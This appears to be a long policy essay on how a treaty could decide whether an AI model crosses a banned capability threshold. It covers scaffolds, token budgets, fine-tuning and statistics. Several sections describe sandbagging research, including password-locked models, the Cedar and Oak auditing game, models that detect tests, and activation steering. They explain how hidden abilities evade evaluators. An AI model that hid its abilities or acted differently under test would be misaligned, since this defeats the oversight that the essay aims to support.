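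The equivalent rule for AI would apply a finding to everything that shares the tested weights. This would suit Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because anyone who stole the public version's weights would get the restricted version's abilities. But it would be wrong for a claim about how the whole product behaves. Anthropic argued in its launch announcement that Fable 5's level of alignment (roughly, how far it avoids harmful conduct of its own) would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model is the same. Anthropic was more careful in the system card, where it described Fable 5's behaviour as generally a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

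SALT II could also be strict because a wrongly counted missile only used up part of a quota, whereas a ban would take a wrongly counted model off the market. A developer should therefore be able to show that a particular copy lacks the ability, for example because compression has destroyed it.

Missiles also have measurable dimensions. SALT II treated a missile as a new type if its length, weight or certain other features differed by more than 5% from those of existing ones. Even with that rule, the United States called the Soviet SS-25 a forbidden new type in the 1980s, while the Soviet Union called it an improved SS-13. Nobody has a comparable measure for AI models. The distance in Gao and colleagues' test doesn't work as one, because some services that claimed to run Llama were further from the original weights than a completely different model would have been. Shared descent is easier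 to define, provided the developer keeps secure records of each change to the weights, as Scher and Thiergart suggest.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, is more lenient. It lets a provider do less testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Roughly, the new model must not score higher on a set of light tests, and the provider must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The provider makes this comparison itself, which is defensible when a mistake would only leave some paperwork missing, but a panel deciding on a ban should run the comparison or at least repeat it.

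Light tests can also miss important differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint both succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow security exercises. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6. A provider that looked only at the exercises might have judged the two models similar.

Developers sometimes apply results from one version of a model to another without directly comparing the two. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its expert exercises on biological and chemical weapons with an earlier version that had no refusal training. It says it didn't directly compare that version with the final model but expects the relevant abilities to be broadly similar. That is plausible, and testing without refusals was the right choice, but a panel should ask for both versions' results on a small set of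 hard tasks.

For a treaty, the rule should probably be stricter in one direction than in the other:

A finding that a model has crossed the threshold applies to every model with the same weights and to every compressed or further trained copy, unless the member responsible proves that the copy lacks the ability. A finding that a model has not crossed the threshold applies only to the version and configuration it describes.

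The first sentence prevents a developer from escaping a ban with a trivial change. The second reflects what happened with Mythos Preview, where a government that had cleared the first checkpoint would have been wrong to assume anything about the next. The drawback of the second is that a developer needs a new finding after every update, even a correction to a system prompt. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website has a procedure that would help here: the agency approves a list of small changes in advance, and the developer reports each one it makes. The list should allow very little further training, since Gao and colleagues found that 42 steps of it can noticeably change a model's answers, although a change in wording isn't necessarily a change in ability.

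The rule covers copies of a model but not its successors. A developer's next model may come from a fresh training run and may lack an ability that the last one had. AISI tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had, but never completed Cooling Tower. A panel should test a successor separately. It should also separately test a small model trained on a banned model's answers, because that model has its own weights.

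The rule also does not apply to earlier versions of a model. Suppose State A's 6 successes in 10 came from the version on sale and State B's 3 in 10 from a checkpoint the developer had saved a month earlier. Both results could be correct, and the panel could find that the version on sale had crossed the threshold without finding that the checkpoint had. But with its training data and one more month of computing, the developer could probably turn the checkpoint into the banned model again. The members would have to decide whether the developer may keep it.

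## How much effort evaluators put into drawing out a capability

Suppose the panel finds that both laboratories in the invented dispute tested identical weights with the filters off. State A still reports 6 successes in 10 attempts, and State B reports 3 in 10. Chance may explain part of the difference, but one laboratory may have worked harder to draw out the capability. Evaluators usually get a lower score than better prompts, tools or budgets would produce, and researchers call this shortfall the elicitation gap. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows what score the best possible methods would produce. But evaluators can keep the weights fixed, vary part of the method and measure how much the score changes.

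### Scaffolds, prompts and tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules players must work out without instructions. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the same weights scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter scaffold. In the Standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter scaffold uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensing the history when it grows long.

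The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard scaffold. Some news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that the two figures came from different tests.

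In July, OpenAI had complained about the Standard scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra later showed a larger gain.

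Some other comparisons have found that changing the scaffold has a much smaller effect. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's two usual general-purpose scaffolds with the programming scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with their models. Anthropic's Claude Code did better than METR's scaffold for the Opus 4.5 model in 50.7% of statistical resamples, which is no better than chance. OpenAI's Codex did better for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. By contrast, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds. The results probably differ because the choice of scaffold matters a great deal when one scaffold withholds something the model needs, such as a memory of its own reasoning, and matters little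 when both provide it.

In an older experiment, METR (2024) ran one version of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, where it succeeded 30% of the time with a simple scaffold. The researchers then improved the prompts, added tools, and had the model propose eight actions at each step so that a second model could pick the best. Success rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two ready-made scaffolds did noticeably worse than the simple one with the same model. METR concluded that small differences in prompting or scaffolding can easily make results worse by accident, so State B's laboratory could have got its low score without intending to hide the ability.

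### Budgets, attempts, hints and safeguards

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and the security company Irregular raised the token budgets in their network security tests, and that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports later estimates of how long a security task the leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

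No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. So if a treaty's protocol had stopped every attempt at 25 million tokens, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview would have scored zero instead of 6 in 10.

Larger budgets help much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models up to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath problems instead of the usual 1 million. Scores rose by 11.7 points on average, though the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, a far larger budget added only 0.3 points. On a set of command-line tasks where evaluators usually stop after 3.3 hours, the extra budget added about 1.3 points. AISI suspects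 that more tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. A model attacking a network can usually see whether a step has worked, so the budget probably matters a lot for Simulation 1.

A model's score can depend on how many answers and attempts it is allowed. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit another answer after a wrong one, within a single attempt, raised scores by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects. Evaluators may also split a fixed budget among several separate attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. With ten short attempts instead of one long one, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%, but three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath. State A and State B could therefore spend the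 same number of tokens and get different results.

Even a very small hint can help. McFadyen and colleagues ran models with and without telling them whether each submitted answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with the hint and 9.3 without it, but on three of the other four benchmarks the hint made no significant difference to eventual success. AISI's network tests also tell models whether they have completed the task. That seems fair for Simulation 1, since a real attacker would know when they had reached the server. But the treaty's words "without human help" should rule out telling the model which machine is badly defended.

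Safeguards have the most obvious effect. The filters on Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, flagged almost every run in one security test. A laboratory that can't have the safeguards switched off may try to trick the model into answering, but that can make the model's answers worse. Riegler and colleagues cite research by Nikolić and colleagues in which models tricked this way lost up to 92% of their accuracy on reasoning tasks. If State A's laboratory had to work around the safeguards, its score would be weak evidence of the most the model can do.

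### Why a success proves more than a failure

These effects support a common view among evaluators that successes and failures are not equally strong evidence. The argument has six steps:

1. A model has a banned ability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions that the rule permits.
2. If evaluators get reliable success under a permitted set of conditions, they have found such a set.
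3. They have therefore shown that the model has the ability, even if every other laboratory failed.
4. If evaluators fail, they have shown only that the model does not succeed under the conditions they tried.
5. Nobody can try every permitted set of conditions, and an untried one sometimes changes the result a great deal.
6. A failure therefore shows only that this particular effort did not bring out the ability.

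The argument depends largely on the words "at least one" in step 1. If the treaty allowed only one scaffold and one budget, evaluators would have no other setup to try, and a failure would be as strong evidence as a success, apart from chance. The argument therefore applies to an ability-based threshold but hardly at all to a test-based one.

Step 5 is a matter of degree. A failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability if evaluators spent only an afternoon trying to draw it out, but fairly good evidence after months of varied effort. When METR worried that it had given Opus 4.5 too few tokens in Claude Code, it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks as its budget grows.

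A score that has stopped rising with one kind of effort may still rise with another. Raising Astra's reasoning setting from "high" to "max" in the Standard scaffold added 7.9 points, while changing the scaffold added 37.2 to the best score. A panel should therefore ask for records showing whether a laboratory varied several parts of its method. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of the full-text papers it checked on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. A panel can conclude very little from a report of failure that omits such details.

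The argument also depends on the success being genuine, and the model may have been lucky. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five independent attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but only about a 2% chance of two or more. A lucky guess is also much less likely in a simulated attack with many steps than on a short question with a numerical answer.

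An engineer may have helped the model by restarting a stuck attempt or rewriting an instruction halfway through, and the final score won't show it. The panel can require complete logs and forbid anyone to intervene in an attempt once it has started. It should also check whether the model cheated. METR runs an automated scanner over its transcripts to look for cheating, and a person then reads the runs it flags.

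An impressive score can come mostly from the scaffold, the software around a model. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a very small language model and asked it to find nine flaws that they had planted in a program. The full system found all nine. When they removed the parts that people had written by hand for the task, the same model found none by the original standard, which required the program to crash, and two by a looser one. They tested only one small model on one program.

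State B could reasonably make this objection to State A's 6 successes. The panel can test it by putting an older, permitted model into State A's scaffold. If the older model also succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, banning the new one would achieve very little, since anyone with the scaffold could use the older model instead. If the older model never succeeds, the new one must be contributing something important. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic has proposed a similar comparison for rating methods of bypassing its safeguards. A method scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result, in an equivalent scaffold and a reasonable time, without extra expert help.

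The scoring may also be wrong. In another experiment by Riegler and colleagues, an AI judge ruled that 40% of 225 attempts to get harmful answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had succeeded. One researcher read all the supposed successes and found no usable harmful content. Only one person read them, but three automated graders using a stricter standard also gave low rates, between about 2% and 12%. Even correct scoring may measure less than people assume. In March 2026 METR reported that software project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI systems' code changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified checks.

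### Whose effort the treaty should count

A genuine success settles the dispute only if the treaty permits the conditions under which it was achieved. The drafters might accept only an agreed protocol, or they might count the developer's best effort, the best that anyone achieves by a set date, or what a particular kind of misuser could afford. Suppose the treaty's annex describes a simple scaffold and a budget of 30 million tokens, and State B's laboratory used both. State A's laboratory built its own scaffold and allowed 100 million tokens. According to its internal records, the developer got 7 successes in 10 with the scaffold it uses for its products. In June a university team tested the model with a new scaffold and got 9 in 10. The panel ran its own test with public tools and 100 million tokens, at $120 an attempt, and got 4 in 10.

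| Whose effort counts | Result that decides the case | At least half? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed protocol | State B's 3 in 10 | no |
| Developer's best | the developer's 7 in 10 | yes |
| Best by any party up to 30 June | the university's 9 in 10 | yes |
| A criminal group with $10,000 and public tools | the panel's 4 in 10 | no |

An agreed protocol makes results comparable, which is why AISI limits its narrow security tests to 2.5 million tokens, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. But AISI's own estimates of 2 hours and 14 hours show how much a fixed budget can understate a model's capability. The drafters could allow for this with a safety margin. In its guidelines for eliciting capabilities, METR (2024) recommends that evaluators aim for a score representing what a model could do after plausible further improvements, partly because someone may modify the model. If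 the drafters expected better scaffolds to add two successes in ten, they could set the threshold for the simple scaffold at 3 instead of 5, and State B's own result would then count as crossing it.

The developer usually knows best how to get good work out of its model. OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models use the settings from its own products, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9%. Under a ban, OpenAI would have an incentive to defend the generic scaffold and the 62.7% instead. A developer could also keep its best result low by not trying very hard or not writing anything down. Outsiders would have trouble catching this, since Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they assessed a score of zero on involving internal auditors. The treaty could require a serious effort and an inspection of the records, but a sincere developer can still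 miss something. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that a developer probably can't stand in for the entire machine learning research community.

Counting the best result by any party avoids this weakness. The software project Strands Agents says in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that it reached 99.95% with Anthropic's Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.16%. The project was promoting its own scaffold, so a panel would want to repeat the run before relying on it. The cutoff date for results also matters. If State A's laboratory tested the model in May and the treaty counted only results up to 30 April, the panel might have only State B's 3 in 10. A state could also keep a powerful scaffold secret until the last day, leaving nobody time to check it. The treaty could prevent this by requiring parties to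 hand over their scaffolds some weeks before the deadline.

The misuser standard is closest to the harm that the drafters want to prevent. McFadyen and colleagues note that results with large budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and those with small budgets about misuse by people with fewer resources. But tokens are often cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's security runs cost about $10 each on average, and none reached $60. A criminal group is therefore more likely to lack the skill to build a good scaffold than the money to run one. If State A published its scaffold, the group could use it, and the result that decides the case would become 6 in 10.

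Requiring a model to succeed in half of its attempts also fits this standard badly. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The panel's ten attempts cost $1,200 and succeeded four times, so each success cost $300. With $10,000 the group could attack networks 83 times and expect to succeed about 33 times, yet the table lists the model as not having crossed the threshold. A treaty that uses this standard should set a maximum cost per success instead of a success rate. Its members would also have to agree on which misuser to name, which is a political choice. If they named a foreign intelligence service, the university's 9 successes in 10 attempts would be a better guide than the panel's 4 in 10.

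If the main worry is theft of the weights, it makes the most sense to count the best result by any party, because a capable thief could try any scaffold. This also suits the hybrid rule, because State A could use its own score of 6 in 10 to prove the ability despite State B's low score under the agreed protocol. The panel would first have to repeat State A's result and check that an older model did much worse in the same scaffold.

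## When fine-tuning reveals an ability and when it adds one

A thief who has a model's weights can fine-tune the model as well as try new scaffolds, and so can the panel's evaluators. But with enough training data, people can teach almost any large model a task. If State B's model completes the simulated attack only after fine-tuning, State A will claim that the training brought out an ability the model already had, and State B will claim that State A's engineers added it. A treaty that disregarded fine-tuning would miss a model whose developer had trained it to hide its skill, but banning every model that somebody could teach to attack networks would ban nearly all large models.

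*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) makes a similar distinction for prompts. It counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt gets good answers from it, and a prompt as unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Training data can also contain a dictionary, which is harder to notice because after training it is in the weights.

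### From a refusal to a missing skill

The easiest case is a model that merely refuses. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first rewarded a copy of the larger model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the copy could still do as well as before on general tests. Because the reward was for complying, the copy had almost certainly already known whatever it then knew about biology.

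A harder case is a model that attempts the task and does it badly on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers could measure the hidden skill with the password, then see how much of it they could recover without it. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. In a separate experiment, very small models that learned to hide a skill from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned to hide it later. Abilities that nobody hid on purpose might also be harder to bring out.

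Some abilities are partly present before fine-tuning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes teaching a model the code numbers in a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms. These codes can't be worked out by reasoning. The model learned some much faster than others, and the speed depended strongly on what earlier training had partly stored. By contrast, if someone invented a code last week and the model gives it after fine-tuning, the trainer supplied it. Most disputed abilities will lie between these cases, so a panel should usually expect to report how much the training contributed rather than a plain yes or no.

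### An auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind trial in which AISI tested whether evaluators can find a model that hides its abilities, or "sandbags". A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Cedar underperformed on many tasks unless it received a secret cue, and Oak did so only on computer security exercises. Baobab, Maple and Yew did not sandbag, though Baobab and Maple had distracting habits such as switching languages. A "blue team" of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging.

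For the first 160 person-hours the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared that only Cedar, which was not honest, was fit to deploy. Yew, one of the honest models, was a copy of a small model, padded to look larger. The team already had the original and knew it was honest. Because the team expected a larger model to do better, Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. Experts from State A could easily make the same error about a model that is simply weaker than they feared.

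The blue team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Cedar's scores jumped after the team fine-tuned it on one correct demonstration, and the team identified it as a sandbagger, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. The team had no time to train Oak on the security exercises. The researchers did so afterwards, and one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The method recovered all the ability that both sandbaggers had hidden. But Baobab, which was not sandbagging, also gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the team continued to suspect it.

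Training was therefore far more reliable at stopping models from hiding an ability than at identifying which models were hiding one. That suits a panel deciding what a model can do, since the panel doesn't have to prove that anybody cheated. But it does have to train the model on the right task. When the team only trained the models not to refuse, refusals almost vanished but the sandbaggers' scores did not improve.

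The trial had one blue team, and both sandbaggers came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that works out for itself when to underperform may be easier to catch, because it may write out its reasoning about doing so, or harder, because it may adapt. Under a treaty, though, a developer deliberately training a model to fool inspectors is a serious possibility, and the trial represents that case well.

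Evaluators can use methods other than fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several, also on models with deliberately hidden abilities, and found that prompting and fine-tuning could work but that activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, failed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) disputes the last result, reporting that a different form of steering did as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning in eleven password-locked models. Steering doesn't change the weights, so State B would find it harder to claim that evaluators had taught its model the ability. However, the new method recovered nothing from models whose developers had suppressed the ability with a technique called circuit-breaking, so its failure would not show that an ability is absent.

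### How much the training supplied

A large gain is poor evidence of a new ability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show why with a formula for training that rewards good answers while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer *y* after training is

q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

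where p(y) is its probability before training, R(y) is its reward, β sets how firmly the training holds the model to its old behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the correct answer earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the correct answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. A model that gave that answer once in a thousand attempts, and so could already produce it, will now give it about 96% of the time. If the original probability was one in a billion, the same training raises it only to about 0.002%.

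Li and Liu call the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a limited budget its "accessible support". Training that makes those behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new ones within reach is creation. The boundary depends on the budget, because an answer that comes once in a thousand attempts is within reach with 10,000 attempts but has only a 1% chance of appearing in the ten attempts of Simulation 1. Li and Liu offer this as a way of thinking about claims and don't propose a single way to measure it, but a panel could take many samples from the model as it was before fine-tuning. If that model succeeds even occasionally, State B can't claim that the training created the skill from nothing.

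Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the training data put into a model. Before the model learns from each example, they calculate how many bits it would take to encode the right answer, given the model's predictions. An answer the model expects takes few bits, and a surprising one takes many. The excess description length is

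EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓ₁ is the number of bits for the first example, ℓ₂ for the second, and so on, and L is the average for new examples once training is over.

Suppose two models are fine-tuned on 100 questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, which takes 2 bits per answer, and finish at 0.5 bits. The first guesses on five questions and then jumps to 0.5, for a total of 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.5 = 57.5 bits. Its EDL is that total minus the 50 bits that 100 answers take at 0.5 bits each, or 7.5. The second improves steadily, for a total of about 125 bits and an EDL of about 75. The second took about ten times as much information from the data to reach the same score, so the first looks like a model that already had the skill.

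Bits are a fairer measure of fine-tuning than the number of examples. A choice among four letters carries at most 2 bits, which may be why the password-locked models needed hundreds of multiple-choice answers but only one long worked solution. Bits can also mislead. Donoway and colleagues, who develop the measure on simple artificial cases, show that one example can reveal a lot about an underlying rule, and that early gains may come from learning the format of the answers.

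### What the data contained and how far the skill spread

One task in the auditing game was tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always played the same way. After training on one successful game, most of the models, including the honest ones, scored close to 100%. They only had to repeat the moves from that game, so learning the task from one example is not evidence that they had a hidden ability.

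State A's laboratory would make this mistake if it trained State B's model on a recorded attack on Simulation 1 and then tested it on Simulation 1. OpenAI's team guarded against it with gpt-oss by training the model on 264 of the easier security exercises and keeping the professional-level ones for the final test. Because the model could browse the web, the team also blocked sites that had published solutions.

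The panel should also ask who wrote the demonstrations. Training on a stronger model's answers can teach a model skills it would never have produced by itself, as Li and Liu point out. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B, though often well short of their full hidden ability. When a model outperforms the only source of its demonstrations, it probably already had at least part of the skill.

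Gains on tasks a model wasn't trained on are weak evidence that fine-tuning revealed a hidden ability, and the absence of such gains is weak evidence that it added one. If one lock covers many abilities, training on one task should release the others, whereas teaching a model chemistry shouldn't improve its programming. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one subject could unlock others, even under different passwords. Similarly, one science demonstration added 17 points to Cedar's score on security exercises. But Oak, which hid only one skill, gained nothing on that skill from training on other tasks, and the honest reference model gained 10 points on reasoning questions after training on a programming example.

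### A comparison model

A better control is to give the same training to another model. Suppose the panel prepares a new set of simulated networks, none of which appears in the training data, and fine-tunes State B's model and a permitted model of similar general ability on the same 50 examples:

| | Success before training | Success after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State B's model | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
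| Comparison model | 18% | 28% | 10 points |

The training alone seems to add about 10 points, because that is how much it added for a model that started at almost the same level. The other 40 points come from something about State B's model that let it benefit far more from those examples.

A hidden skill could be the missing explanation, but the table doesn't prove it. State B's model may learn faster or know more about the software in the examples. The comparison model may have learned less from the demonstrations because their style suited State B's model better. If the comparison model's developer had also trained it to hide its abilities in a way that fine-tuning doesn't easily undo, the 10 points would be too low a baseline.

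The 40 points also don't measure the size of a hidden skill. Oak's password raised its score on the security exercises by 13 points, while one demonstration raised it by about 35. Subtracting the 10 points that the honest reference model gained on a different test would still leave 25, nearly twice the 13 points that the password revealed.

The panel could learn more by repeating the training with 1, 5 and 20 examples and with several comparison models. If State B's model reached 65% after one example, the best explanation would be a hidden or barely hidden skill. If its score rose steadily with more examples, the training was probably teaching the skill.

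For some purposes the panel doesn't need to know whether fine-tuning revealed the ability or added it. A criminal who has both models and trains each on the same 50 examples can succeed 70% of the time with State B's model and 28% of the time with the other. For him, State B's model adds 42 percentage points. A treaty meant to protect against theft of the weights could reasonably count the 70%, provided a thief could afford the training.

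### OpenAI's test of its open models

For the gpt-oss release, OpenAI applied its capability threshold to fine-tuned models. Under its framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and several million dollars to spend on computing. They trained gpt-oss on biology problems, giving it a web browser, and separately on security exercises.

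The biology scores improved substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The researchers attribute the gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. On the professional security exercises, the gain was small enough to be chance, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The released model had never refused the security tests, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too early.

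The fine-tuned models mostly scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below High. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). These results are much better evidence that the ability is missing than a failed test of the released model would be. However, OpenAI used small training sets and simple scaffolds, and it was judging its own product.

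The study had no comparison model in the sense of the table above. OpenAI fine-tuned its own models but compared them with other companies' open models as released, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what those models could do in the worst case. They also warn against looking only at how much one release adds, because a series of small increases could still reach a dangerous level.

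### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen cars once ran cleaner during official emissions tests than on the road because their software detected the test. Greenblatt and colleagues mention the case as a precedent for hiding a model's capabilities from auditors. A language model may not need special software to detect a test. Taylor and colleagues cite research showing that leading models can often detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently as a result. The difference need not be sandbagging, since a model might also be more cautious in a test or try harder.

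Evaluators can make a simulation look more like a real network and compare test results with records of what the model does for ordinary users. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, though users' tasks are rarely as hard as a test's. Fine-tuning helps only if the improvement carries over beyond training. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model might perform well wherever it detects training, for example on tasks with easily checked answers, and continue to underperform elsewhere.

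Training with rewards is less effective here than training on demonstrations. Without good demonstrations, trainers can let the model try a task and reward its successes, but if it always fails, there is nothing to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reward training usually recovered hidden programming skills but did badly in mathematics when the model's visible answers were very poor. For a network attack, the panel could ask human experts to write demonstrations, so it should seldom have to depend on rewards alone.

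### What testing from outside can never exclude

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that if a strong model gives exactly the replies a certain weaker model would give, an evaluator who only sends inputs and reads replies cannot tell which model produced them. A weaker model cannot imitate a stronger one in the same way, because it must treat alike any inputs it cannot distinguish, and an evaluator who can distinguish them will eventually notice. Such tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound.

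Trying harder to draw out the ability doesn't help against a perfect imitation. But real imitations may be imperfect, and Mahran's theory doesn't consider whether a model could work out the replies it would have to give. Cedar's imitation fooled the transcript readers, but a detector that examined Cedar's internal activity gave persistently high readings for deception. The blue team didn't trust the detector because they had seen it give false alarms.

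Fine-tuning goes beyond this limit because it changes the model, and in Mahran's terms a model with new weights is a different agent. This avoids the problem of imitation, but the result is about the new agent, and evaluators need the controls above to connect it to the old one. In the invented dispute, State A could never rule out a hidden ability through an ordinary account with the developer. If State B wants a finding that its model is below the threshold, it should have to let the panel train a copy.

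The treaty could then avoid the argument over what was already in the model by fixing how much training counts:

> Before a test, the panel may fine-tune a copy of the model on at most 500 examples, spending at most $50,000. The examples must not include the test or its solution. The panel must give a permitted model the same training and report both models' results.

The figures are only illustrations. Such a limit makes sense because, as Donoway and colleagues explain, people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability that a model already has, while teaching a new one requires more information. A limit of one example would have been enough for Cedar and Oak but not for the password-locked models that answered multiple-choice questions. Members that fear foreign intelligence services would want a limit closer to the millions of dollars in OpenAI's test, and would have to accept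 a ban that covered more models that had to be taught the ability.

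## Chance, scoring rules and agreement between laboratories

Two laboratories testing the same weights will probably report different scores, even if the treaty fixes the scaffold, the budget and the amount of fine-tuning and both comply. A model can act differently on each attempt, and some tasks suit it better than others. People or programs also decide which attempts count as successes, and each laboratory has its own computers and habits. A panel needs to know how large a difference these things can produce before it treats two scores as contradictory.

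### Why identical runs differ

A language model normally picks each token at random from several likely ones. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature 0 it should always pick the likeliest token, and so repeat itself exactly. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested this by running three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model, scaffold and temperature. One combination scored 21.4% in one run and 26.4% in another.

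Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread in scores, because rounding errors and the way servers process requests in batches still change some tokens. Two attempts at the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and the model may then follow a different plan to the end. DeepSWE, a model fine-tuned for programming, also scored lower at temperature 0, averaging 20.4% compared with 31.4% at temperature 1 with the same scaffold. A laboratory that used temperature 0 to make its test repeatable would therefore have underestimated the model's capability.

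Running the test more often reduces the error, but slowly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* estimates how many runs of the 500 tasks are needed to detect a real improvement. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports the estimates as about 9 runs for an improvement of 2 points and about 36 for 1 point, so detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs. Simulation 1 is a single task that each laboratory attempted ten times, so its error is far larger than that of a benchmark with 500 tasks.

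### Three successes against six

The panel wants to know the model's true success rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed if a laboratory could make an unlimited number of them. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, and a 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty. The exact method for counts sets the lower end at the success rate that would produce a result this high or higher only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end at the rate that would produce a result this low or lower only 2.5% of the time.

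The interval runs from about 7% to 65% for State B's 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for State A's 6 in 10. Both intervals contain 50%, so neither result shows which side of the threshold the model is on. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed 6 or more times in ten attempts about 38% of the time, and 3 or fewer times about 17% of the time.

The two results don't clearly conflict with each other either. If the 9 successes and 11 failures were divided at random into two groups of ten, the split would be at least as uneven as the real one about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). By convention, statisticians usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5%.

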